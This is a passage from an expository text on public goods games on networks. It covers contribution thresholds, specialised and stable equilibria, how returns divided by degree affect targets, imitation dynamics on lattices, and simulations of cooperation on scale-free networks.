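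The thresholds for overlapping pools assume that a player contributes to all its pools or to none. If a player can instead choose pool by pool, at a fixed cost for each, it contributes to every pool with fewer than r members. On the four-leaf star at r = 2.5, both members of each leaf's pool contribute to it, and nobody contributes to the hub's pool. If the hub must choose between all and none, it contributes to all five pools, because it gains 0.25 on each of the four small pools and loses only 0.5 on its own. A leaf facing the same choice contributes to neither of its pools, because it would gain 0.25 on one and lose 0.5 on the other. Having to treat all pools alike makes the hub contribute to one more pool and each leaf to one fewer.

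Players may also choose how many people share their output. In *Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks*, Solimine and Boosey (2021) tested a rule close to the split-output rule in groups of four. In each round, a player decided how many of 20 tokens to share and with whom. The experimenters multiplied the shared tokens by 1.6 and divided the proceeds equally between the player and the chosen recipients. A shared token returned 0.8 to its owner with one recipient, 0.53 with two and 0.4 with three, so each extra recipient reduced the owner's return while the total stayed at 1.6. Self-interested players would share nothing, but the subjects did share.

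### Diminishing returns

In the linear game, every unit is worth the same. Economists who study public goods on networks usually assume diminishing returns instead, as when the first street lamp on a dark road is worth more than the tenth. They follow the model that Bramoullé and Kranton introduced in *Public goods in networks* (2007).

Let xᵢ now be any amount from zero upwards, and let Tᵢ be the total that player i and its neighbours contribute. Player i's payoff is

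πᵢ = b(Tᵢ) − c xᵢ,

where the benefit b rises with the total but ever more slowly, and each unit costs the contributor c. The good is non-rival, so nothing in the formula depends on degree. The player keeps adding units as long as the next one brings a benefit greater than c. It stops at the target T*, where the slope of the benefit has fallen to the cost: b′(T*) = c. If its neighbours already provide the target or more, it contributes nothing. If they provide less, it makes up the difference:

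xᵢ = max(0, T* − what i's neighbours contribute).

For example, if b(T) = 2√(10T) and c = 1, the target is 10. A player whose neighbours contribute a total of 7 adds 3, and one whose neighbours contribute a total of 12 adds nothing.

Contributions with this property are strategic substitutes, meaning that a player gives less when its neighbours give more. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2011) cites evidence from India's green revolution, where farmers experimented less with new crops when their neighbours experimented more. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) describes how the effect alternates along a chain of links. If a neighbour's neighbour gives more, the neighbour gives less, and the player has to give more to compensate.

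### Specialists and free-riders

A Nash equilibrium is a set of contributions from which no player can gain by changing only its own contribution. Bramoullé and Kranton paid particular attention to specialised equilibria, in which every player either contributes the full target, as a specialist, or contributes nothing.

In such an equilibrium, no two specialists are neighbours, since each would then already receive the target from the other and would stop contributing. Every free-rider has at least one specialist as a neighbour, since otherwise it would receive nothing and would start to contribute. Graph theorists call a set of nodes with these two properties a maximal independent set. One can build such a set on any network by picking a player, ruling out its neighbours, picking another from those who remain, and continuing until nobody is left. Every network with two-way links therefore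 has at least one specialised equilibrium.

The four-leaf star has two equilibria. In one, the hub provides 10 and the leaves free-ride. In the other, each leaf provides 10 and the hub free-rides on all 40. With b(T) = 2√(10T), the total payoff is 90 in the first and 80 in the second. The hub-only equilibrium has the higher total payoff for any benefit function with diminishing returns, because the leaves together provide 30 more units than the hub would, and each extra unit benefits only the hub, by less than the unit cost c.

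On other networks, the best specialised equilibrium depends on how much people value units beyond the target. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016) prove in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* that if extra units are worth almost as much as they cost, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is one whose specialists have the most links in total. If extra units are worth almost nothing, the best equilibrium is the one with the lowest total cost, which on networks without cycles is the one with the fewest specialists.

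Adding links does not always help. Suppose two stars have four leaves each, and each hub is its star's specialist. If a new link joins the hubs, each receives 10 from the other and has a reason to stop contributing, although eight leaves depend on them. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that a new link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to provide it, so total welfare can be higher in a network with some links missing.

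A specialised equilibrium is less certain to exist when benefits flow only one way, as when a town upstream cleans a river. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, give the example of three players in a circle, each of whom benefits only from the previous one. If the first player provides, the second free-rides, so the third has to provide, and then the first has no reason to. The only equilibrium is for everyone to provide half the target. Letting benefits flow both ways along one of the three links creates a specialised equilibrium, and in general making links two-way never destroys one. Deciding whether a given one-way network has a specialised equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks, but large random networks almost always have one.

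Finding an equilibrium can also be hard when contributions are all or nothing and players differ. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) reviews proofs that the problem is then NP-hard in general, though fast methods exist for networks sufficiently similar to trees.

### Which equilibria last

The model usually has more than one equilibrium, and often infinitely many. If two players have only each other as neighbours, any split of the target between them is an equilibrium. Bervoets and Faure searched the 11.7 million different connected networks of ten players in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (2018) and found that at least 99.5% have a continuous range of equilibria.

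Some equilibria collapse after a small disturbance. Suppose the hub of the four-leaf star is the specialist and lets its contribution slip from 10 to 9.9. Each leaf adds 0.1 to get back to the target. The hub now receives 0.4 from the leaves and cuts its contribution to 9.6, so each leaf raises its own to 0.4. The hub's next contributions are 8.4, 3.6 and 0, and the leaves end up contributing everything. The leaves-only equilibrium does not collapse this way, because the hub receives four times its target and does not react if one leaf slips.

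Bervoets and Faure restate Bramoullé and Kranton's general condition that an equilibrium with no others arbitrarily close to it is stable exactly when it is specialised and every free-rider has at least two specialist neighbours. Where equilibria form a continuous range, no single one can be stable, but the whole range can be. Bervoets and Faure prove that any equilibrium or range containing a largest possible set of specialists is stable, so every network has at least one stable equilibrium or range. On the star, that set is the leaves, so the stable equilibrium is the one with the lower total payoff.

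The hub-only equilibrium also depends on neighbours' contributions being perfect substitutes for a player's own. Bramoullé and colleagues let each unit from a neighbour count as δ units, with δ between 0 and 1. On the four-leaf star, everyone contributes when δ < 1/4, and only the leaves contribute when 1/4 ≤ δ < 1. The hub can be the sole contributor only at δ = 1, because at any lower value the leaves receive less than their target and contribute the difference.

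For networks in general, Bramoullé and colleagues found a single equilibrium whenever δ is below −1/λ, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. Allouch extended their result to players who respond nonlinearly to their neighbours in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods on Networks*. The four-leaf star has λ = −2, so the condition guarantees a single equilibrium for δ below 1/2, although with equal targets the star has only one for δ up to 1.

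Naghizadeh and Liu's result explains the gap. On a network with two-way links, the eigenvalue condition is necessary and sufficient for every combination of targets to have a single equilibrium. Suppose δ = 0.8, each leaf has a target of 10, and the hub has a target of 30. In one equilibrium, the hub alone contributes, providing 30, which counts as 24 to each leaf. In another, only the leaves contribute, providing 10 each, which counts as 32 to the hub. Naghizadeh and Liu also prove that at least one equilibrium exists for any combination of targets, as long as contributions are substitutes.

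Bervoets and Makihara, in *Public Goods in Networks*, show that if players start out identical, raising a free-rider's target can reduce total contributions. In the four-leaf star with δ = 0.4 and all targets at 10, each leaf provides 10 and the hub provides nothing. If the hub's target rises to 19.6, the hub provides 10, each leaf cuts back to 6, and the total falls from 40 to 34.

### Dividing by degree when returns diminish

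The standard model has equal targets because it does not divide anything by degree. One can derive what such a division would do from the condition that sets the target. Suppose that, as under the focal-pool rule, a player benefits from its equal share of the neighbourhood's total and not from the total itself:

πᵢ = b(Tᵢ/(kᵢ + 1)) − c xᵢ.

An extra unit now raises the player's share by only 1/(k + 1), so the target satisfies

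b′(T*/(k + 1)) / (k + 1) = c.

A higher degree has two opposing effects. Each unit contributed adds less to the player's share, which discourages contributing. But the share is also smaller for any given total, and with diminishing returns a player with a smaller share values an increase more. The shape of b determines which effect is stronger.

With a logarithmic benefit, b(y) = a ln y, the slope is a/y. The condition becomes a/T* = c, so every player's target is a/c, whatever its degree. Dividing by k + 1 inside the logarithm only subtracts a constant, a ln(k + 1), from the payoff. This lowers the payoffs of well-connected players the most, but it doesn't change anyone's incentives, so the equilibria are the same as in the standard model.

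With a square-root benefit, b(y) = 2a√y, the slope is a/√y and the target is (a/c)²/(k + 1), so players with more neighbours now want a smaller total. If a² = 10 and c = 1, the hub of the four-leaf star has a target of 2 and each leaf has a target of 5. The hub can no longer be the only provider, because if it contributed 2, each leaf would add 3 to reach its own target. The hub would then receive 12 from the leaves and stop contributing. In the only equilibrium, each leaf contributes 5 and the hub contributes nothing.

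A benefit that levels off has the opposite effect. With b(y) = −a/y, the player gains a lot from having some of the good but little from having more than enough, as with drinking water. The target is then √(a(k + 1)/c), which rises with degree.

| Benefit from a share y, with c = 1 | Hub's target | Leaf's target | Specialised equilibria on the four-leaf star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√(10y) | 2 | 5 | leaves only |
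| 10 ln y | 10 | 10 | leaves only, or hub only (unstable) |
| −20/y | 10 | 6.3 | leaves only, or hub only (both stable) |

In the last row, the hub contributes 10 while the leaves need only 6.3. If the hub's contribution falls to 9.9, the leaves still contribute nothing, so the hub-only equilibrium survives a small drop that would undo it in the standard model. Dividing by degree can therefore remove the equilibrium in which the hub provides for everyone, leave it as fragile as before, or make it robust.

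For all three benefits, the slope of b is proportional to y^(−σ), where σ is 1/2 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the levelling benefit. The target is then proportional to (k + 1)^(1 − 1/σ). A productivity r that multiplies the pool enters the condition only through r/(k + 1), so doubling the size of a player's neighbourhood has the same effect on its target as halving r. In the linear game, a higher r can only encourage contributions. With a logarithmic benefit it makes no difference, and when σ is above 1 it reduces contributions, because players can meet their needs with less.

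Whenever targets fall with degree, provision moves towards the periphery of the network. If a player has only one neighbour, and that neighbour has other neighbours too, everything the first player receives also reaches the neighbour. If the neighbour contributed anything, its total would equal its target, so the first player's total could be no higher than that target. But the first player has a higher target, so it would add more. In equilibrium, the player with one neighbour therefore provides its whole target and the better-connected neighbour provides nothing. On a line of four players, the standard model has three specialised equilibria. With the square-root benefit, the only one that remains an equilibrium is the one in which the two end players provide.

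Specialised equilibria still exist on every network with two-way links, even though players' targets now differ. The construction from the standard model works if each step picks the remaining player with the highest target, because each player ruled out then has a specialist neighbour whose target is at least as high as its own. With the square-root benefit, players with the fewest neighbours have the highest targets, so the construction starts with them.

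The split-output rule gives a different result, although its thresholds in the linear game match those of the focal-pool rule. Suppose player i's benefit is b(Σ r xⱼ/(kⱼ + 1)), so that each contributor's output is divided by the contributor's own k + 1. If only the hub of the four-leaf star contributes, all five players receive the same amount. The hub stops when the r/5 it gets back from one more unit is worth only c, the cost of that unit. At that point, a leaf would get back r/2 from a unit of its own, which is worth 2.5c to it. Every leaf therefore wants to contribute, and the hub-only equilibrium disappears for any benefit with diminishing returns, including the logarithm.

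## Imitation on networks where everyone has the same degree

When every node has the same degree k, every player has the same self-interest threshold, a productivity of r = k + 1. If cooperators survive below this threshold, imitation among neighbours must be the cause, because no player has a better position than any other.

Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, isolated the effect of having fixed neighbours. Their control simulation kept the group size at k + 1 but drew each player's group afresh from the whole population at every step. Cooperators then survived only when r exceeded the group size, as in a well-mixed population. On lattices, where neighbours stay the same, some cooperators survived at lower values of r. In another version of the control, any two players who compared payoffs also belonged to each other's groups. Cooperators died out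 even when r was above the group size, because a defector compared with a cooperator always had that cooperator to exploit.

### The edge of a cluster

Players who copy their neighbours come to resemble them, so cooperators on a lattice form clusters. Hauert explains that clustering reduces exploitation because cooperators then share most of their pools with one another. A player inside a cluster has only cooperators to copy, so the cluster grows or shrinks at its edge, where cooperators and defectors compare payoffs.

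Suppose cooperators fill one half of a large square lattice and defectors fill the other half, with a straight edge between them. Pools overlap and a cooperator pays one unit into each. A cooperator on the edge belongs to five pools:

- The pool centred on the cooperator behind it contains five cooperators.
- Its own pool and the two centred on the cooperators beside it contain four each.
- The pool centred on the defector opposite contains one.

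These pools hold 18 units in total, so the cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector opposite belongs to one pool with four cooperators, three pools with one cooperator each, and one pool with none, so it earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27, which is less than half the self-interest threshold of 5.

But the edge does not stay straight, because players change strategy one at a time. The table gives, for several positions on the square lattice, the productivity above which a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector.

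| Position of the cooperator | Focal-pool rule | Overlapping pools |
|---|---|---|
| On a straight edge | 1.67 | 2.27 |
| At the corner of a large square cluster | 2.5 | 3.13 |
| Directly behind a defector who has taken one place in a straight edge | 5 | 2.78 |
| Beside that defector | never | 8.33 |
| Alone among defectors | never | 8.33 |

A defector who replaces a cooperator on the cluster's edge has cooperators on three sides. At r = 4 with overlapping pools, it earns 10.4, the cooperators beside it earn 7.8 and the one behind it earns 12.6. Defection can therefore spread along the edge, but the defector can also return to cooperation by copying the cooperator behind it. Under the focal-pool rule, the defector earns 2.4 and the cooperator behind it earns 2.2, so defection can also spread into the cluster.

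For the focal-pool rule, Flores and colleagues express all such comparisons in one formula. A cooperator earns more than a defector when r exceeds (k + 1)/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the number of cooperating neighbours the cooperator has minus the number the defector has. In simulations with almost no noise in imitation, the level of cooperation changed only at r = (k + 1)/2 and r = k + 1, which correspond to Δ = 1 and Δ = 0. Between those values the outcome depended on the lattice:

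- On the square lattice with four neighbours, defectors eliminated the cooperators.
- On the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours, clusters grew while lines of defectors penetrated them, so both strategies persisted. The kagomé lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners, behaved similarly.
- On the honeycomb lattice, where everyone has three neighbours, clusters could neither grow nor be invaded. The only cooperators left were in clusters that had formed by chance in the random starting arrangement.

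Above r = k + 1, cooperators took over on all of these lattices.

### The threshold under weak selection

For a large network in which everyone has k neighbours and no two of them are neighbours of each other, the critical productivity is

r* = (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

This formula applies to overlapping pools under death-birth updating and weak selection. *When selection pays* (Han, Chen and Szolnoki, 2024) takes it from earlier work that used pair approximation, and Wang and Su recover it from an exact calculation.

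Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, explain how pair approximation works. It assumes an infinite population, equal degrees and no triangles of linked players. It then tracks two quantities, the fraction x of cooperators and the probability q that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Under weak selection, q settles long before x changes much, at

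q = ((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1).

When everyone has four neighbours and 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 40%, and a defector's neighbour with probability under 7%. Copying alone produces this difference, before payoffs have any noticeable effect. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) checked approximations of this kind against simulations and found that they held on rings and on random networks with equal degrees.

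| Neighbours (k) | r* with death-birth updating | Self-interest threshold (k + 1) | Gap | Gap as a share of k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.57 | 5 | 1.43 | 29% |
| 8 | 7.36 | 9 | 1.64 | 18% |

The gap between r* and the self-interest threshold is 2(k + 1)/(k + 3), which is below 2 for every k. With 50 neighbours, r* is 49.1 and the threshold is 51, so local interaction makes hardly any difference.

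Rewriting the condition r > r* shows why the advantage fades:

r/(k + 1) + 2r/(k + 1)² > 1.

The first term is the cooperator's own return. The second is how much more a cooperator receives from other cooperators nearby than the player competing against it does. Doubling the neighbourhood size halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter.

Under pairwise comparison, the second term is zero because a player compares itself with an immediate neighbour, and on average the two benefit equally from the other cooperators around them. Under death-birth updating, players compete for a vacant place next to them, so competitors are usually two steps apart. At that distance, a cooperator's surroundings differ more from a competitor's, which gives the cooperator an advantage.

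For pairwise comparison in a population of N, Wang and Su obtain

r* = (N − 1)(k + 1)/(N − k − 1).

The threshold under pairwise comparison is always above k + 1 and approaches it as the population grows. On a square lattice of 100 players, the threshold is 5.21 under pairwise comparison and 3.77 under death-birth updating. With 25 players, the thresholds are 6 and 4.6. Under weak selection, imitators who use pairwise comparison therefore need a higher productivity than self-interested players, even though their neighbours are fixed.

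### What clustering adds

Pair approximation leaves out triangles. The exact result for a large network includes the clustering coefficient, C:

r* = (k + 1)²/(k + 3 + (k − 1)C).

Wang and Su derive this for death-birth updating on networks where every node occupies an equivalent position, as on a lattice. On a square lattice where each player has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, 12 of the 28 pairs of neighbours are linked, so C = 3/7. The threshold is 81/14, about 5.79, compared with 7.36 for eight neighbours and no clustering.

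Clustering matters because a contribution to a neighbour's pool can benefit players two steps away. The pool is shared among the contributor, that neighbour and the neighbour's other neighbours, who have no link to the contributor if the network has no triangles. Triangles make some of them the contributor's neighbours too, and these are more likely to be cooperators, so more of the benefit stays among cooperators. Wang and Su note that death-birth updating also makes players compete over two steps, the same range over which the pools spread benefits. Under pairwise comparison, clustering does not affect the threshold on these networks.

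The formula gives the following thresholds for common lattices. Perc and colleagues list the clustering coefficients of the first four.

| Lattice | Neighbours | Clustering | r* with death-birth updating | Self-interest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Square | 4 | 0 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Kagomé | 4 | 1/3 | 3.13 | 5 |
| Triangular | 6 | 2/5 | 4.45 | 7 |
| Square with diagonal neighbours | 8 | 3/7 | 5.79 | 9 |

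The square and kagomé lattices have the same degree, so the difference between 3.57 and 3.13 is due to clustering alone. With clustering, the threshold can be more than 2 below the level at which contributing is in a player's self-interest, as it is on the last two lattices. But since the clustering coefficient C cannot exceed 1, the threshold on a large network cannot fall below half the size of the neighbourhood.

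### Lattice simulations with stronger selection

Simulations can also cover cases in which payoffs strongly affect imitation. Physicists usually describe the strength of selection, w, by its inverse, the noise K = 1/w. At K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who earns 0.2 more with probability 0.88.

In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert simulated the focal-pool rule on square lattices with sides of 400 to 2,000 players. They used pairwise comparison with a small cost for changing strategy. Cooperators died out below r = 4.526. Just above that value, they survived in isolated colonies that drifted, merged and split. Their frequency rose roughly with the square root of the distance above the threshold, so a small increase in productivity had a large effect near the threshold.

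Szabó and Hauert also used pair approximation for the same game and obtained a threshold of 2.694. The error is large because pair approximation ignores correlations among more than two players, which matter a great deal when cooperators form compact colonies. Wang and colleagues caution that pair approximation is not exact under strong selection.

Cooperators survive at lower productivities when pools overlap. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* reports that on the square lattice at intermediate noise, cooperators coexisted with defectors between r = 3.74 and r = 5.49 and eliminated them at higher r. The table lists results for the square lattice with four neighbours, all under pairwise comparison.

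| Rule | Noise | Cooperators survive above |
|---|---|---|
| Focal-pool | K = 0.001 | 5 |
| Focal-pool | K = 0.1, with a small cost of changing strategy | 4.53 |
| Overlapping pools | intermediate | 3.74 |
| Overlapping pools | very high (weak selection) | 5 |

Under pairwise comparison, strong selection can thus give cooperators an advantage that weak selection does not. However, these simulations measure survival, whereas r* is based on the fixation probability.

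### Noise and indirect links

When people play in pairs, whether noise helps cooperators depends on the lattice. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared pair games with group games on square, honeycomb and triangular lattices. The lattices had sides of 400 to 1,600, half the players started as cooperators, and the simulations ran for up to 100,000 rounds of updating. The researchers scaled productivity and noise by group size to make the comparison fair.

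In pair games on the square and honeycomb lattices, cooperators did best at an intermediate level of noise. On the square lattice, the critical productivity returned to 2, the group size, when noise became very small or very large. On the triangular lattice, cooperators did best with almost no noise. In their review, Perc and colleagues attribute this difference to the triangular lattice's overlapping triangles, which the kagomé lattice also has.

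In group games, this difference disappeared. On all three lattices, the critical productivity fell steadily as noise approached zero. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same pattern on a random network where everyone had four neighbours.

This happens because shared pools create indirect links between players. On a square lattice, a player's neighbours to the north and east aren't linked to each other, but they share that player's pool. These indirect links complete the triangles that the square lattice lacks, so it behaves like the triangular lattice. The triangular lattice already has triangles, and moving from pairs to groups of seven on it changed the critical values but not the pattern.

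Shared pools remove the difference in how cooperation responds to noise, but the square and kagomé lattices still have different thresholds under death-birth updating. The focal-pool rule creates fewer indirect ties, and Flores and colleagues found that clustering helped cooperators under it. At K = 0.1, the kagomé lattice had more cooperators than the square lattice at the same productivity. Across the two-dimensional lattices, more neighbours also meant more cooperation at the same r/(k + 1), but players with more neighbours needed a higher productivity r.

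### Very large groups

In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) tested whether the critical productivity on a lattice approaches the well-mixed value, r equal to the group size G, when groups become very large. They centred a group on every player on a square lattice, so that each player belonged to G overlapping groups, and increased G from 5 to 445. Depending on the version, players could copy only their four nearest neighbours, anyone in the group centred on them, or anyone with whom they shared a group.

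The critical value of r/G fell as groups grew, so large groups did not behave like a well-mixed population. It fell most when players copied only their nearest neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that cooperators gain when players earn their payoffs from a wider circle than the one they copy. In earlier results for pair games, by contrast, cooperation declined as the two circles became less alike.

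The result concerns productivity relative to group size. If r/G is 0.24 in a group of 301, r is about 72, far above the value required in a group of five, so the result is compatible with Hauert's observation that larger groups require a higher productivity. The result also depends on strong selection. Under weak selection, when players copy anyone in their own group by pairwise comparison, the threshold on a very large lattice is r = G for every group size.

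The benefit of large groups was limited because a few surviving defectors could reverse the spread of cooperation. Szolnoki and Perc started simulations from prepared blocks of cooperators and defectors, at productivities too low for cooperators to survive. With G = 5 and r/G = 0.74, defectors advanced steadily until they had replaced all the cooperators. With G = 301 and r/G = 0.24, cooperators first expanded and almost wiped out the defectors. But the few remaining defectors then belonged to hundreds of groups made up almost entirely of cooperators, and they earned so much that their neighbours began to copy them. Defection eventually took over the whole lattice. A run with G = 445 and r/G = 0.6, in which players could copy anyone who shared a group with them, ended the same way.

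When players received a payoff only from the group centred on them, large groups still helped, but less consistently. If players could copy anyone who shared a group with them, the critical r/G was lowest at an intermediate group size and rose again for larger groups.

### Changing the number of pools

Han and colleagues let players form groups with only some of their neighbours. Each player has k neighbours, forms every possible group of n that includes itself and n − 1 of them, and earns a payoff only from those groups. With death-birth updating and weak selection, pair approximation gives

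r* = kn/(k + n − 1).

For eight neighbours and groups of five, r* is 3.33, compared with 7.36 when every neighbourhood forms a pool. Han and colleagues checked this by numerically solving the equation for the fraction of cooperators, and found that defectors took over at r = 3.33 and cooperators at r = 3.34. Much of the reduction comes from the smaller groups, since a contributor gets back r/5 per unit contributed instead of r/9. Divided by group size, the threshold falls less, from 0.82 to 0.67.

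If n = k + 1, each player forms a single group with all its neighbours, which is the focal-pool rule. The threshold is then (k + 1)/2, or half the self-interest threshold:

| Neighbours, without clustering | r*, focal-pool rule | r*, overlapping pools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.36 |

Group size cannot explain this difference, because the contributor's own return is the same under both rules. But with overlapping pools, part of the benefit goes beyond the contributor's immediate neighbours, the players most likely to share its strategy. Under strong selection and pairwise comparison, however, overlapping pools had the lower threshold on the square lattice. Which rule favours cooperation more therefore depends on how players imitate, even when all have the same degree.

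### Pools with different multipliers

Even when everyone has the same degree, some groups may be more productive than others because they have better projects. *Group diversity promotes cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) gave each group its own multiplier, drawn from a uniform, exponential or power-law distribution. The last two produce many low values and a few very high ones. At a noise level of 0.1, all three distributions increased cooperation. The uniform distribution generally helped most and the power law least, although cooperation under the power law was the least sensitive to noise. For the exponential and power-law distributions, a moderate amount of variation worked best.

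A likely reason is that variation creates places where players gain from their own contributions. Suppose the average multiplier on a square lattice is 4, below the self-interest threshold of 5. A player whose five pools have an average multiplier of 5.5 still gains from contributing. Cooperators can establish themselves around such players and spread from there.

This advantage requires selection strong enough for local differences to matter. Under weak selection, the condition for cooperation is linear in payoffs and weights every pool on a lattice equally. The condition therefore depends only on the average multiplier, so unequal multipliers leave r* unchanged if r is defined as that average.

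Perc (2011), in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, instead gave each player a scaling factor that determined how much of the public good it received. On square and triangular lattices and on random networks with equal degrees, uniformly distributed factors sustained more cooperation than exponentially distributed ones. Earlier work on pair games, by contrast, had found that the most unequal distributions helped cooperation most.

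## Networks with hubs: what simulations found

On a scale-free network, players differ widely in how many pools they belong to, and pools differ just as widely in size. Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the overlapping-pools game on such networks in 2008 and compared the two cost rules. Many later studies build on their model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations* (Santos, 2012) describes it at length.

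### The 2008 simulations

The simulations used three types of network, each with 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. Every player had exactly four neighbours on the rings and on one type of random network. The third type was scale-free. Half of the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators.

In each generation, every player compared its accumulated payoff with that of one random neighbour. If the neighbour had earned more, the player copied it with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference between the two. Santos ran each simulation for 100,000 generations and averaged the fraction of cooperators over about 2,000 more. In *evolutionary dynamics of collective action*, a talk about the same work, Pacheco (2009) gives the length as a million generations. Each data point combines 1,000 simulations, 100 on each of ten networks.

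Santos reports the results as r divided by the average degree plus one, which here is r/5. In a well-mixed population, cooperation wins when this value is above 1. The table shows roughly where cooperators begin to survive.

| Pools that count towards a player's payoff | Cooperator pays into each pool | Everyone has four neighbours | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own only (focal-pool rule) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
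| Its own and its neighbours' | 1 (cost per game) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Its own and its neighbours' | 1/(k + 1) (cost per individual) | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The first row shows that unequal pool sizes alone gave scale-free networks no lead. A value of 0.7 means r = 3.5, and at that productivity the players with only two neighbours, who make up half the population, would gain from contributing anyway. When players also took part in their neighbours' pools, the threshold on scale-free networks fell to 0.5. Dividing each cooperator's contribution among its pools then halved it. Perc and colleagues put this threshold at 0.3 in their review, but either figure is less than half the value for networks with equal degrees. They add that cooperators took over scale-free networks completely at productivities where none survived on networks with equal degrees.

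Self-interest can't explain the result with cost per individual. The smallest pools on these scale-free networks have three members, so a contributor gets back at most r/3 for each unit contributed, or 0.42 at r = 1.25. Nobody gains from contributing until r is above 3, which is 0.6 on Santos's scale.

The results were almost the same with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 players. They also held when players updated by pairwise comparison, when they updated one at a time, and when they occasionally changed strategy at random. But cooperation on scale-free networks declined as the average degree rose from 4 to 16 and then 32, even at the same value of r divided by average neighbourhood size.

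Huang, Wu and colleagues had already found an effect similar to the 2008 study's in *The public goods game on homogeneous and heterogeneous networks* (2007), using pairwise comparison. Their scale-free networks had 4,000 players with an average degree of 4, and each cooperator contributed a fixed total. Defectors disappeared at a much lower productivity than on a square lattice. Yet contributing was no more profitable for the average player, since the average self-interest threshold was close to the lattice's value of 5 when cooperators split their contribution equally.

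Santos's 2008 results show that hubs help cooperation most when the cost is per individual. Perc and colleagues summarise this correctly, as do Peña and Rochat, but Manfredi and colleagues write that hubs help most when the cost is per game.

### Why cooperators hold the hubs

With cost per individual, a hub with 99 neighbours contributes only 0.01 to each of its 100 pools, so a defector in any one pool earns only 0.01 more there than the hub. But the hub collects from all 100, so it usually earns far more in total than its neighbours, and they copy it. If the hub cooperates, its imitators start to contribute to pools it shares, and its payoff rises further. If it defects, its imitators stop contributing and its payoff falls.

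Santos works through this with a double star, in which two hubs are linked to each other and each has its own leaves. Suppose each hub has 18 leaves, r = 1.3, and everyone cooperates except one hub. With cost per individual, the defecting hub earns 7.03, the cooperating hub 6.61, and each of the defecting hub's leaves −0.09. The gap between the defecting hub's payoff and its leaves' payoffs is much larger than the gap between the two hubs' payoffs, so the leaves are more likely than the cooperating hub to copy the defecting hub. After two of them do, the defecting hub earns 6.31 and the cooperating hub 6.55, so the defecting hub may now copy the cooperating one.

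In the same calculation with a cost per game, the cooperating hub contributes 20 units instead of one, so the defecting hub stays ahead for much longer.

| Double star with 18 leaves per hub | Cost per individual | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the defecting hub must lose before the other hub earns more (r = 1.3) | 2 | 13 |
| Productivity above which the cooperating hub earns more, once all 18 have defected | 0.20 | 1.11 |
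| Productivity above which the converted hub earns more than its 18 defecting leaves | 1.14 | 2.11 |

The last row concerns recovery, in which a hub that has switched to cooperation must turn its defecting leaves back into cooperators. With cost per individual, the hub earns more than these leaves even at quite low productivities, because its own contribution is small and it also receives a share of the other hub's pool. In Santos's simulations of double stars at r = 1.3, a single defector placed on either hub first turned its leaves into defectors, then became a cooperator, and finally the whole network cooperated.

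The cost rule makes no such difference to a lone cooperator. If only one player contributes, switching from cost per individual to cost per game multiplies everyone's payoff by that player's k + 1, so the order of payoffs stays the same. A lone cooperator at the hub of a star with n leaves earns more than the leaves when

r > 2(n + 1)/(n − 1),

which is 3.33 for four leaves and 2.04 for 99. If the leaves have other neighbours, so that each leaf's pool has g members, the required productivity is g/2 times as high.

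On the simulated scale-free networks g is at least 3, so a lone cooperator can't succeed anywhere at r = 1.25. It gets back less than it contributes, so its payoff is negative, while no defector earns less than zero. The cooperation in the 2008 simulations therefore depends on starting with many cooperators. The simulations show that cooperators can persist on a network with hubs once they are common, but not how they become common.

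Individual runs follow the course the double star suggests. Santos tracked players by degree in a run with r = 1.7 and cost per individual. The 17 players whose degree was at least a third of the highest soon all cooperated, and they kept cooperating. Defection spread at first among the less connected players, but most of them later switched to cooperation. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a run at r = 1.6, which ended with 68% cooperators. Almost all the hubs cooperated and rarely changed strategy, and the remaining defectors had few neighbours.

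### Which nodes the hubs are linked to

Rong and Wu (2009), in *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks*, varied how often players were linked to others of similar degree. Cooperation was harder to establish and sustain when hubs were mostly linked to other hubs. The hubs formed a core with little influence on distant, poorly connected players, and defection spread easily among those players. The double star might suggest the opposite, because there the cooperating hub converts the defecting one through the link between them.

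When hubs were mostly linked to players of low degree, cooperators persisted at very low productivities. Rong and Wu attribute this to the lack of contact between hubs, which lets most of them keep their initial strategy. A cooperating hub can thus use links to other hubs to convert defecting ones, but these links also expose it to rivals with payoffs as large as its own.

Pool sizes probably matter too. A large hub's self-interest threshold is about 3 if each of its neighbours has two neighbours, but about 100 if each has 99.

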